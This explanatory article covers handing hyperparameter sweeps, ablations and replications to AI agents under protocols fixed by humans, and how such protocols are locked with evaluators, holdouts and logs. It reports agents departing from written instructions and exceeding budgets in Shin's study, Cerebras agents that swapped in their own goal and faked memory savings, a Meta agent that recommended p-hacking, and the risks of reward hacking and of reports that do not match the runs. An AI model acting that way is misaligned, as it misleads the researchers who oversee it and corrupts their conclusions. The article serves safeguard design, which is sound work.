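# Delegating hyperparameter sweeps, ablations and replications to AI under experimental protocols fixed by humans

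## What the human fixes and what the AI does

Machine learning researchers spend a good part of their time on experiments that need more labor than thought. They train one model under dozens of settings, remove a component to see whether it mattered, or try to reproduce a published result. In the mid-2020s they began handing this work to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. The human writes a protocol that fixes the question, data, metric, budget and rules, and the agent runs the experiments within it.

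According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, while high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. A researcher who writes a protocol in the evening and reads the result in the morning hasn't seen the choices the agent made overnight. Which conclusions the researcher can trust depends partly on those choices and partly on the protocol.

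### The vocabulary, on one small example

A neural network can learn to sort small color photographs into ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. CIFAR-10 is the standard collection of such photographs. The network learns from *training data*. It guesses the class of each labeled picture, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. Someone has to choose certain numbers, called *hyperparameters*, before training starts. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, the batch size sets how many pictures go into one adjustment, and the depth sets how many layers the network has. A *run* is one execution of the training with one choice of hyperparameters and one seed.

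Training draws on chance for the network's starting weights and for the order of the pictures. A computer imitates chance with a pseudorandom number generator, and the *seed* is the number that initializes the generator, as Bethard explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022). Reusing a seed repeats the same random choices, while changing it gives new ones. Changing only the seed can change the score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 setup averages 94.42% accuracy, but some seeds reach above 95%, which removes more than a tenth of the errors. Bethard reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half of them. One such use is to fix a single seed and call the result replicable.

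Researchers most often delegate three jobs. A *hyperparameter sweep* is a set of runs that vary the settings, either to find good values or to compare two methods fairly. Four learning rates, three batch sizes and three depths make 36 configurations, and five seeds for each make 180 runs. An *ablation* removes or replaces one component to measure what it contributes. If the training program randomly flips pictures left to right, the researcher switches the flipping off, trains again and measures how far the accuracy falls. A *replication* is an attempt to reproduce a published result, from the original code or from the paper's description. For the classifier, that means getting 94.4%, give or take the variation between seeds.

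Anyone who picks the best of 180 runs needs to know whether it is really better or just scored well by chance, so the pictures outside the training data should be split into two sets. The agent sees its scores on the *search data* and uses them to choose its next run. It never sees the *holdout*, which serves only to score what the search has selected. (Most papers call these the "validation set" and "test set", with varying discipline about who looks at the second.) *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes an experiment that splits the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures into two halves and trains 60,000 networks, identical except for the seed, at each of several training lengths. If a seed that does unusually well on the first half also beats the average on the second, it produced a better network; otherwise it merely suited the first 5,000 pictures. The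 same reasoning applies to a learning rate, an architecture or anything else chosen because it scored well.

### The protocol and the choices outside it

A protocol for the flipping ablation might contain the following:

- the question: does random flipping raise accuracy, and by how much?
- the data, with the division into training data, search data and holdout
- the metric, and the *evaluator*, meaning the program that scores each run and that the agent may not change
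- the budget, say 180 runs or one night on one graphics processor
- the permitted changes: the agent may edit the training code but not the data or the evaluator
- the reporting rules: list every run, and give averages over seeds instead of the best score

Real protocols vary a lot in how much of this division of labor they spell out. In Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small and widely copied setup for training a language model overnight, the human writes a file of instructions, the agent edits one training script, and the file containing the data preparation and evaluator stays unchanged. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter protocol, in which agents reproduced a published simulation study of Higgs boson decays. Before anyone evaluated the large final sample, the team froze the definition of the measured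 quantity, the selection thresholds, the seeds and the statistical procedure. The agents inspected software, wrote scripts, diagnosed failures and proposed control experiments. The humans set the objective, authorized every large production job and every change to a frozen definition, and decided what to claim.

When humans fix the protocol matters as much as what they fix. Someone who picks a threshold after seeing the results can favor the result they hoped for, even if they mean well. The system in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which automates empirical social science, makes this order explicit with three human decision gates: the research question, whether the study design can identify the effect in question, and publication. The gates hold a study to commitments that people made before they could see the later results.

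The agent decides whatever the protocol leaves open, including which runs to launch and in what order, how to write the code, how to handle crashes, when to stop (if the budget hasn't settled that) and what to put in the report. Even decisions that look routine can affect the conclusion. According to one reader's notes on *karpathy/autoresearch*, the instructions tell the agent to use its judgment about crashes, fixing easy bugs and giving up on fundamental ones. Suppose the deeper versions of the classifier crash because they run out of memory. If the agent gives up on them, a summary that says "shallow networks worked best" would be true only of the networks that fit in memory.

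People who have left agents unattended for long periods tend to favor firm wording in the protocol. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) describes an agent that designed ways for a mobile network to share out transmission power. Because an unattended agent "acts upon whatever latitude the charter leaves it", the team phrased the ban on editing the evaluator as an obligation. A colleague who ran a comparable charter with comparable prompts got a different design and a lower score, because chance affects which idea an agent tries next and an early divergence redirects the rest of the search. The protocol therefore does not determine the outcome. The agent's path is a source of random variation, like a seed, and the only way to learn how much a conclusion depends on it is to repeat the whole search.

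A protocol can specify too much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that workflows prescribed by humans often constrained their agents needlessly and made the results worse. People also keep stepping in during the work. OpenAI counted at least one human intervention in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A human who controls only the protocol is therefore an extreme case, though overnight and multi-day runs come close to it.

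### From grid search to coding agents

People have long delegated the runs themselves to computers. In grid search, the traditional form of the sweep, a human lists a few values for each setting and a computer tries every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Fourteen settings with three values each make about 4.8 million combinations, which would occupy one machine for 45 years at five minutes a run. Random search, which James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio championed in 2012, draws combinations at random and covers more values of each setting in the same number of runs. Bayesian optimization, which spread through machine learning at about the same time, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next configuration.

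AutoML (automated machine learning) widened what the computer could choose. Auto-WEKA (2013) selected the learning algorithm together with its settings. Auto-sklearn (2015) also used results from earlier datasets, and from 2017 neural architecture search tried out network designs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that all of these worked in constrained search spaces with success criteria that a program could check. The rule for choosing the next trial was also public, and in the mature tools the user declares it before the search begins and it stays fixed throughout, as *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) notes.

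Coding agents relax both conditions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which has a focused mode that starts from human-written code templates and an open-ended mode that doesn't use them. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a pipeline in which coding agents build the baselines and ablations, run the experiments and write the report. Karpathy's autoresearch was the example that drew public attention. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

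Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He answered that older architecture search was far weaker, because "this is an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code" and learning from its previous experiments. The two sides may be talking about different things. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) concedes to the critics that agents offer little beyond the classical tools if they only adjust numeric settings within a fixed architecture. The remaining dispute is about agents that can do more than that.

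Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's own task. They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each, with three seeds. Most methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers chose, but one agent could rewrite the training code. The score measures how well the trained model predicts text, and lower is better. Every method started from about 0.991.

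| Method | What it could change | Best score, mean of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a classical Bayesian method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | training code | 0.9770 |
| Hybrid of a classical optimizer and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

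The critics are right about the narrow case, in which the agent could only choose settings. It settled early into a small region of the space and lost to random search. An agent that could also edit code did better. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the spread between seeds, and with three seeds it is fairer to call it a tie. These models date from early 2026, so the ranking may not hold for later ones. The best result came from a hybrid in which the classical optimizer shared its internal state with the language model on 30% of the trials, which suggests that classical optimizers are still useful.

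When an AI agent replaces a grid search, what the agent can change matters more for trust than the score it achieves. A grid search can only try the settings on its list, so no one has to enforce that limit. An agent that edits code can change the loss function, the order of the data or, unless something prevents it, the scoring. It can also change its search method partway through, so that even a careful reader of the protocol does not know how the search was run.

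### Why alignment researchers want the division

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have a particular reason to want agents in this role. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and every hour spent on a well-specified problem is taken from the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. They propose handing the well-specified problems to agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which covers the same experiment, acknowledges that the chosen problem had a single, objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are not so neat.

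*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a spectrum from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on which answers are correct, to fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. The case for delegation is strongest at the crisp end. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* extends the case somewhat further, to empirical alignment work in general, arguing that this work looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. It concedes that such work is still harder to judge than tasks where progress means raising a number, and that conceptual work is even harder.

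Some evidence also supports leaving the design to people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, accept that agents can optimize a defined metric. They asked recent frontier models to discover, on their own, a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. The test covered only one technique, so its result should be given limited weight.

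Bowkis and colleagues raise a harder objection to the boundary itself, arguing that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgment calls about details. In automated red teaming, where agents probe a model for bad behavior, someone has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read transcripts and how to present the findings. Delegating the execution also delegates those decisions. Sweeps, ablations and replications are crisper than red teaming, but handling the memory crash above takes the same kind of judgment. Wen and colleagues expect the scarce skill to become designing evaluations that agents can optimize without overfitting, which would make the protocol even more important.

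### Three questions for the morning after

Suppose the agent reports that the classifier reaches 95.1% with flipping and 94.4% without it. The agent might have broken the rules by training on the holdout or altering the evaluator. It might also have done some *reward hacking*, raising the measured score without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. A reviewer can check for these problems in the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs.

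An agent can follow every rule in the protocol and still produce a *selection effect*, the bias that arises when someone reports a result because it looked good. If 95.1% is the best of forty seeds and 94.4% is an average over five, flipping may have had no effect, since the standard setup can exceed 95% with some seeds.

The report may also not match the runs. The figure of 95.1% could come from an earlier version of the code, from a run that stopped halfway, or from no run at all. Checking this requires *provenance*, a link from each reported number to the run that produced it. Public work often lacks these links. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, a reader can run the experiment again but cannot tell which original run produced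 the number.

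## How a protocol is locked

Most protocols of this kind have the same five parts: written instructions for the agent, an evaluator it is not allowed to edit, a script it is allowed to edit, a budget, and a log of every run. Many of them are modeled on Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026. How strictly the rules are enforced varies a lot. A program enforces some of them, while others are only written instructions that the agent may or may not follow.

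### Karpathy's autoresearch

In autoresearch, the data preparation and evaluator are in `prepare.py`, which is fixed. The agent may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight adjustments) and the training loop. Karpathy describes the human's job as programming `program.md`, which contains the agent's instructions, and leaving the Python code alone.

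The agent makes a change to `train.py`, saves it with git (a program that stores every version of a set of files), trains a small language model for five minutes and reads the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. Each attempt gets a line in a results file, with the version, the score, the memory used, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

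The score is in *bits per byte*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a piece with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. The evaluator adds up these bits over a validation text that the model has not trained on and divides by the text's length in bytes:

bits per byte = (1 / number of bytes) × Σ −log₂ p(piece | everything before it)

A lower score is better. Models split text into pieces differently, and a model that uses shorter pieces makes more predictions, each of them easier. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of pieces keeps such models comparable.

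In one overnight session that March, the agent took the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a 2.8% drop. It first applied changes that had helped in an earlier session, such as a smaller batch and a ninth layer. It then found new improvements, notably in the weights' starting values and in weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. Two of the earlier changes, a short warm-up of the learning rate and a particular seed, did not carry over. The seed's earlier gain was luck, because changing the seed doesn't improve the training method.

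The instructions can leave the agent room for judgment in applying the keep-or-revert rule. A user's adaptation of Karpathy's instructions for Apple computers tells the agent to weigh each gain against the complexity it adds, so an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of awkward code. Autoresearch also has no holdout. It uses the same validation text to choose which changes to keep and to compute the final score, so 0.9697 probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is.

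### What the time limit builds into the answer

Every candidate gets the same five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding start-up, regardless of its size. This lets the agent compare very different designs, but it also favors those that learn fast, because a large model takes longer for each training step and completes fewer of them. Karpathy acknowledges that the search finds the best model for one machine in that time, and that people with other hardware can't compare their scores with its results.

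The Apple version shows how much the hardware matters. Autoresearch defaults to eight layers, but according to the adapted instructions, four typically beat eight on an Apple machine because the smaller model fits more training steps into the five minutes. Identical runs there also differ in speed by 3 to 5% because of heat and scheduling, so they don't all get the same amount of training.

Longer limits have the same effect. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) concerns networks that learn to predict how a physical system develops, in this case sound waves scattering through a maze. When the search was repeated with a limit of 36 hours per run instead of 12, it selected a gentler learning-rate schedule and a model that needs substantially more compute. The best configurations from both searches were still improving when their time ran out. The 12-hour search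 therefore shows which configuration does best under that limit, but not which would be best with enough training.

Findings from short runs can still be useful at longer training budgets. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on Karpathy's setup with ten minutes of training per run. They gave the ideas from searches on this benchmark to a new search, which could select, combine and modify them, and trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the reference program at essentially the same size. This is decent evidence that ideas carry over after another round of selection, but it doesn't show whether a ten-minute winner, retrained unchanged, would still win at an hour. Testing that requires retraining both the winner and the baseline for longer, which takes two extra runs per seed.

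### Shin's three searches

At the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted autoresearch to economics and added a holdout. Economists have long worried that a researcher can try many versions of an analysis and publish the one that worked. An agent makes each extra version nearly free, so Shin wanted a record of all of them. Lightly simplified, the loop is:

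```
given: instructions C, evaluator S, search data D,
       starting script T0, budget K

best = T0
best_score = S(T0, D)

for k = 1 to K:
    agent reads the log and writes a new script Tk
    score = S(Tk, D), or "crash"
    add (k, Tk, score, keep/discard/crash) to the log
    if score is better than best_score:
        best = Tk
        best_score = score
    else:
        restore best

after the search:
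    researcher scores best once on the holdout
```

The instructions put logging before the decision to keep or revert a change, so an interrupted session still leaves a record of its last experiment.

The agents worked on the open problem of combining 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one forecast. The simple average is famously hard to beat. In 2019 Shin and Francis Diebold proposed a method called peLASSO, which drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest toward equality. When its two tuning parameters were set to the best values in hindsight, peLASSO's typical error was 7% below that of the simple average, but the 2019 paper gave no rule for choosing the values in advance. Shin asked the agents for a rule that used only data available before each forecast.

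Three fresh agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, each started from the simple average with a budget of about 200 experiments. They ran 232, 228 and 201 experiments, 661 in total. Of these, 149 improved on the best score so far, 504 did not, and 8 crashed. The search data ended in 2016. Shin assembled the holdout, which covers the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the searches were over. The table gives each method's root mean squared error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the method beat the average.

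| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, tuned in hindsight for each period | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| Best average of up to 6 forecasters | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Same, with the averaging window also chosen | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three searches beat every older method on the search data. On the holdout, search 1's advantage over the simple average shrank from 14% to about 6% and search 2's from 49% to 19%, while search 3 did 9% worse than the average. Search 3 had beaten search 1 on the search data, so anyone choosing between them by those scores would have picked the wrong one.

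I would put only moderate weight on the two successes, to judge by Shin's own tests.

With so few quarters, chance could account for either gain (the one-sided p-values are 0.18 and 0.13). The failure is also uncertain, because search 3's result moved from 1.089 to 0.962 when Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources, though it was still worse than the average once 2020 was left out. The language model may have learned about the years 2017 to 2025 from its training text, and a holdout can't protect against that. Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof, and warns that a researcher who repeatedly consults it and revises the method turns it into search data.

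Shin also tested simpler versions of each winner. Nearly all of search 2's advantage came from one step, which corrects each forecast by 80% of the latest error. Without that step, the holdout score was 0.990. Search 3's last additions, mainly a blend with a second method, improved its search score from 0.869 to 0.808 but worsened its holdout score from 1.020 to 1.089.

### Rules in code and rules in words

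The agents had instructions to concentrate on peLASSO: "Do not try to combine with other methods." Further down, the same instructions were to combine earlier near-misses or try more radical approaches when out of ideas. All three agents began with standard ways of tuning peLASSO and moved away from it as gains became harder to find. Search 3 stayed closest, but by experiment 138 its best script mixed in 20% of another method, and later 30%. Search 1 ended up weighting forecasters by their errors in the last two quarters, raised to the power of −14. Search 2's final script doesn't use peLASSO, but ranks the forecasters by recent accuracy, takes the median of the best ones and applies the correction.

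Holdout scores were best for the search that strayed farthest and worst for the one that strayed least. The agents may well have found a good way to combine forecasts, but the answer to the question in their instructions was mostly negative. The simpler versions that kept to peLASSO scored between 1.005 and 1.027 on the holdout, slightly worse than the simple average. Someone who saw only the winning scores could easily conclude that Shin's tuning problem was solved.

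Shin explains the drift by separating two sets of scripts. One contains every script that passes the rules a machine can check. The other contains the scripts the researcher had in mind. In a grid search the two coincide. When an agent writes code, the first set can be much larger, and the score rewards it for exploring the difference. The rules in Shin's protocol varied in how firmly they held:

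| Rule | What held it in place |
|---|---|
| Use only data from before each forecast | The evaluator passed only past data to the script |
| Edit only one file | Version history, which reveals a violation afterwards |
| Stop at about 200 experiments | A counter that blocked new sessions but did not stop a running one; the largest overshoot was 32 |
| Do not combine peLASSO with other methods | Words only; all three searches departed from it |

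The ban on editing the evaluator in autoresearch is also only a written instruction. In the Apple version, one instruction is to minimize changes to `prepare.py`, and another is to make none.

Several later protocols move such rules into code. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the instructions and scorecard are read-only. Before the first run, the team recorded a hash of the data and evaluator, which changes if anyone alters the files. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a program outside the agent's code measures the score and running time, so printing a better number does not improve the score.

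Code can also enforce side conditions that would otherwise only be requests. In the Apple instructions, memory is a "soft constraint" that should not "blow up dramatically". Chen and colleagues instead write such conditions as inequalities. When the goal is the smallest possible model, their evaluator accepts a candidate only if it scores below 1.05 bits per byte, needs at most 239.1 million operations per token and uses at most 44.0 GiB of memory in training. It counts an experiment against the budget of 100 as soon as GPU computation starts, even if the run fails or the agent abandons it. The benchmark also keeps its own log and selects the best valid candidate regardless of the agent's preference.

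None of this would have kept Shin's agents on peLASSO, because no one has a simple test for whether a script "combines methods". Shin could have allowed changes to only the two tuning parameters, but then search 2 would not have found its method. A researcher who wants good forecasts can let the agent try other methods and rely on the holdout, but one who is studying a particular method has to enforce the limit in code or have someone read the log.

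An overnight experiment at the chip company Cerebras went further off course. According to Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), its staff asked agents to run a large model in at most 20% of its normal memory. The agents instead investigated how few of the model's sub-networks it needed to keep 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by masking sub-networks but leaving them in memory, which saved no memory. In a more tightly scoped experiment on Karpathy's training task, two models had stayed on course and found the same improvement. Cerebras plausibly credits the tighter scope, but the memory task was also much harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

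### A contract for the report

A/B experiments offer a different test of the distinction. A company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that retrieves and diagnoses such results. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and ordinary code computes every number in the tables and figures of the agent's report.

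The reporting tool enforces a template. It releases a report only if every required section has content and every table and figure points to the output of an analysis program. Otherwise, the model has to repair the report. For the three most common types of report, the template made repeated answers to the same prompt more consistent than free-form writing did, but consistent reports can still be wrong.

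The team also had the agent draft answers for a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill and no outputs to cite. Correctness, as judged by another language model, "dropped meaningfully". Daley and colleagues regard this as their clearest evidence that the contract is what keeps the agent's answers correct. The result supports that claim only partly, since forum questions may be harder. They also point out a weakness of written instructions that Shin's study doesn't cover. Their agent loads instructions as needed, and if it never loads the relevant one, it won't follow it and no error appears.

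The contract didn't stop the agent from giving bad statistical advice. In a number of sessions it recommended *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. For example, it suggested removing the readings from unfavorable days. Some users invited this, such as by asking whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, and occasionally they succeeded. A report on the remaining days could fully satisfy the template, with every number correctly computed and traceable to its source, because the template governs where the numbers come from and the days are chosen before that.

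Meta now audits finished sessions for requests and proposals of this sort. Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that people fixed before the experiment began. The duration, at least, is easy to enforce in code, because a program can be written to compute a launch result only for the days fixed in advance. Whoever is debugging needs to be free to look anywhere, so the lock would have to apply only to the final decision.

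### Predictions written before the run

A protocol can also require the agent to commit to a plan before running an experiment. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent logs its motivation, the exact change and the computing budget before it submits each experiment. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026), the agent can act only by filling in one of two forms. To propose an experiment, it must state a hypothesis, the settings to change, the mechanism it expects, a comparison with the best result so far, and a numerical result that would count as failure.

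The prediction makes a disappointing result harder to explain away, because the log records what the agent expected. A separate program labels each run confirmed, regressed or within noise by comparing its score with the previous best, regardless of the prediction. The agent uses the second form to request an end to the search, and the program rejects the request unless the agent has reached the target or completed at least six experiments across at least four kinds of change. Karpathy instead instructs the agent never to stop.

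This protocol also restricts the editable script more tightly than the others do. The agent may change only the values of existing settings in a marked region of the file, and the program rejects any other edit. Jain and Linares used it to train small networks that steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. In the first task, where the spacecraft had to meet a target, the agent ran 57 experiments, and its best run missed by 0.094 meters on average.

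Jain and Linares report an average over new seeds instead of that figure. They first ran a default configuration with ten seeds, which missed by an average of 4.04 meters (standard deviation 0.26). Then they retrained the agent's leading candidates with new seeds. The protocol accepts a candidate only if its average beats the default by at least two of those standard deviations and it meets the safety conditions with every seed. The accepted network missed by 0.101 meters on average, about 15 standard deviations better than the default. A different network produced the best single run.

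In the second task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and rerunning with new seeds made more of a difference. The best single run, after 23 experiments, scored 0.33 (lower is better), but the same configuration averaged 0.61 with new seeds and varied widely. A wider network averaged 0.38 and stayed safe with all ten seeds, so it became the reported result.

Finally, a program undid the agent's changes one at a time. For docking, more demonstrations and longer training were enough to pass the check. For the first task, five changes mattered individually and four seemed not to, but removing those four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 meters. There is strong evidence that the final networks are good, at least in simulation, but weaker evidence about how well the agent searches, because it ran only one search per task.

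### The AI Scientist with and without a template

The AI Scientist's two modes show how much depends on who writes the measurement code. In the template mode, a human supplies a program that already reproduces a simple training run. The agent plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, with a two-hour limit on each and up to four attempts to repair a crash. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes users who expected to need only a prompt but had to provide a research goal, a program defining the data and training, a plotting program and some starting ideas, all in a special format. They saw this as a significant limit on the system's autonomy, but the limit is useful to someone who wants to know what an experiment measured. The template is still a weaker lock than Shin's, because the agent modifies the supplied code as it works, so the template fixes the starting point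 more than what the agent may change.

In the template-free mode, the agent writes the experiment from scratch and can choose public datasets. The humans fix a broad theme, a time limit of one hour per experiment and four stages: a first working version, hyperparameter tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Within each stage, the agent builds a tree of programs, each a repair or refinement of an earlier one. A language model decides which to develop further based on their scores, how training went and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next. Some branches only repeat an experiment with different random seeds, so the paper can report averages and spreads.

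The agent therefore writes the code that computes the scores, and a model chooses among programs by judgment instead of by a fixed rule. Clune lists incorrect implementations of the main idea and errors in carrying out experiments among the common failures. The template-free mode still produced the system's best-known success, when one of three papers submitted to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference scored above the acceptance threshold. People didn't edit the papers, but they selected the most promising outputs at each stage, partly for whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Without a locked evaluator, they had to check this by reading the code after the agent had written it.

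## Hyperparameter sweeps run by agents

Anyone can check a good configuration from a sweep by training it again. A claim that method A beats method B is harder to check, because it depends on which settings the agent tried for each method and how many runs it did for each.

### How a program picks the next run

Random search needs only a range for each setting. The program draws a value from each range, trains the model, records the score and repeats until the budget runs out. For settings such as the learning rate, it usually draws on a logarithmic scale, so values between 0.001 and 0.01 come up as often as values between 0.01 and 0.1. The runs are easy to do in parallel because none depends on another, but this also means the search doesn't use earlier failures to choose later settings. When Ferreira and colleagues compared search methods on Karpathy's task, 56% of the random configurations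 ran out of memory.

Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to choose the next configuration. After a few random runs, the program fits a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the score of any untried configuration, with an uncertainty. One common surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar configurations get similar scores, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the configurations already tried. An *acquisition function* then uses these predictions to rate how worthwhile each run would be. The program trains the configuration with the highest rating, adds the result to its data and refits the surrogate.

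A popular acquisition function is expected improvement. If lower scores are better and the best score so far is b, then

EI(x) = E[max(0, b − score(x))]

Suppose b is 0.976. The surrogate predicts 0.975 for one configuration, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.980 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.010. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvements are about 0.0011 and 0.0023. The program runs the second configuration, despite its worse prediction, because its greater uncertainty makes a large improvement more likely.

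TPE, the best classical method in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, makes a similar trade-off differently. It sorts past runs into good and bad, then prefers values common among the good runs and rare among the bad. Only 11% of its runs ran out of memory.

Early stopping saves computing time by ending weak runs. In successive halving, the program might train 27 configurations for one minute each, then the best nine for three minutes each, the best three of those for nine minutes each, and the last one for 27 minutes. Even if it restarts every survivor from scratch, the sweep takes 108 minutes, compared with 729 minutes for training all 27 configurations for 27 minutes each.

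Stopping weak runs early works only if early scores predict final ones, and sometimes they don't. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained language models with eleven optimizers and found that the error curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls toward the end of training, so an early cut can drop the optimizer that would have finished best.

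### How an agent picks it

An agent has no surrogate by default. It reads the log of earlier runs, often along with the training code and error messages, and proposes what to try next. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* describes one such cycle. The agent gets the 20 best configurations with their scores, a summary of the designs in recent runs, notes on the last ten failures and the rules for writing a configuration. It replies with three to five ideas. A separate program expands the promising ones into small sweeps, for example over learning rates, then removes near-duplicates and queues the rest.

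The agent can use information that a surrogate lacks. It may have learned from its training text that features from a video model should suit a video task, and it can read an error message and repair the code. But it follows no explicit rule when choosing a configuration, and it need not account for uncertainty. Almost none of the runs crashed for the agent that Ferreira and colleagues restricted to 14 settings, but the agent barely explored. Its steps from one configuration to the next were about a seventh the size of TPE's.

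Two other methods built on the same language model, by contrast, ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their runs, about as often as random search, even though they could see the full history. Stronger models seem to run out of memory less often. Claude Opus 4.6, which could edit the training code, did so 5% of the time.

### 10,469 runs on dashcam videos

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* also contains an unusually large record of what agents do with this freedom. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on recognizing collisions in 1,500 dashcam videos for 27 days, using up to 16 GPUs. They chose a backbone (a pretrained network that turns each video frame into numbers), an encoder that combines the frames, a pooling method, a loss function and the training settings. These choices allow 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning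 rate. The agents and the automatic sweeps produced 42,042 candidates, of which 10,469 ran.

The paper's author, Xiaoyi Li, examined whether the agents found better designs or only tuned hyperparameters. Li grouped the runs by architecture, the combination of backbone and encoder, and split the variance of the scores into between-group and within-group parts. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variance, leaving 6% for hyperparameters.

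The 94% figure comes from 838 runs in groups of very different sizes. When Li drew ten runs from each group instead, it fell to 50%. The figure also depends on what the agents tried, since including a few very poor backbones makes the choice of backbone explain much of the variance. Among runs with the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Most of the discovery was therefore the choice of one good backbone from six, which a researcher could probably have found by testing each a few times.

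The comparison with standard search is also weaker than it looks. The score here is average precision, which measures how well a model ranks collisions above harmless clips, with 1 being perfect. After 50 runs, the agents had reached 0.985, against 0.965 for configurations that a program drew at random and trained from scratch. TPE reached 0.987, but it could choose only among configurations that the agents had already proposed. Picking from that pool at random did just as well. Li did not run TPE from scratch, so the study shows that agents beat random sampling on this task but not that they beat a good classical optimizer. (The scores are also hard to square with the paper's own list of best configurations, which tops out at 0.9245.)

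During much of the campaign, a bug made the training program ignore the agents' choice of loss function. The program also averaged the frames even when a configuration specified a different pooling method. Another bug loaded the wrong data split and contaminated the scores of 8,730 runs. Until humans found the faults, the agents kept proposing and comparing settings that had no effect.

If the code ignores a setting, a sweep over it still produces a ranking, because scores vary by chance. One quick safeguard is to run each setting once with an absurd value and check that the score changes by more than chance would explain.

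### Giving the agent a surrogate

Agents can invent new options, while surrogate models keep better track of the options already tried. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song et al., 2026) combines the two on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The language model names the settings worth varying in the training script and proposes a pool of candidates. A Gaussian process, the surrogate, then picks one by expected improvement. When progress stalls, the language model can add a setting, such as a switch for a mechanism that the script lacked, which adds a dimension to the surrogate's input.

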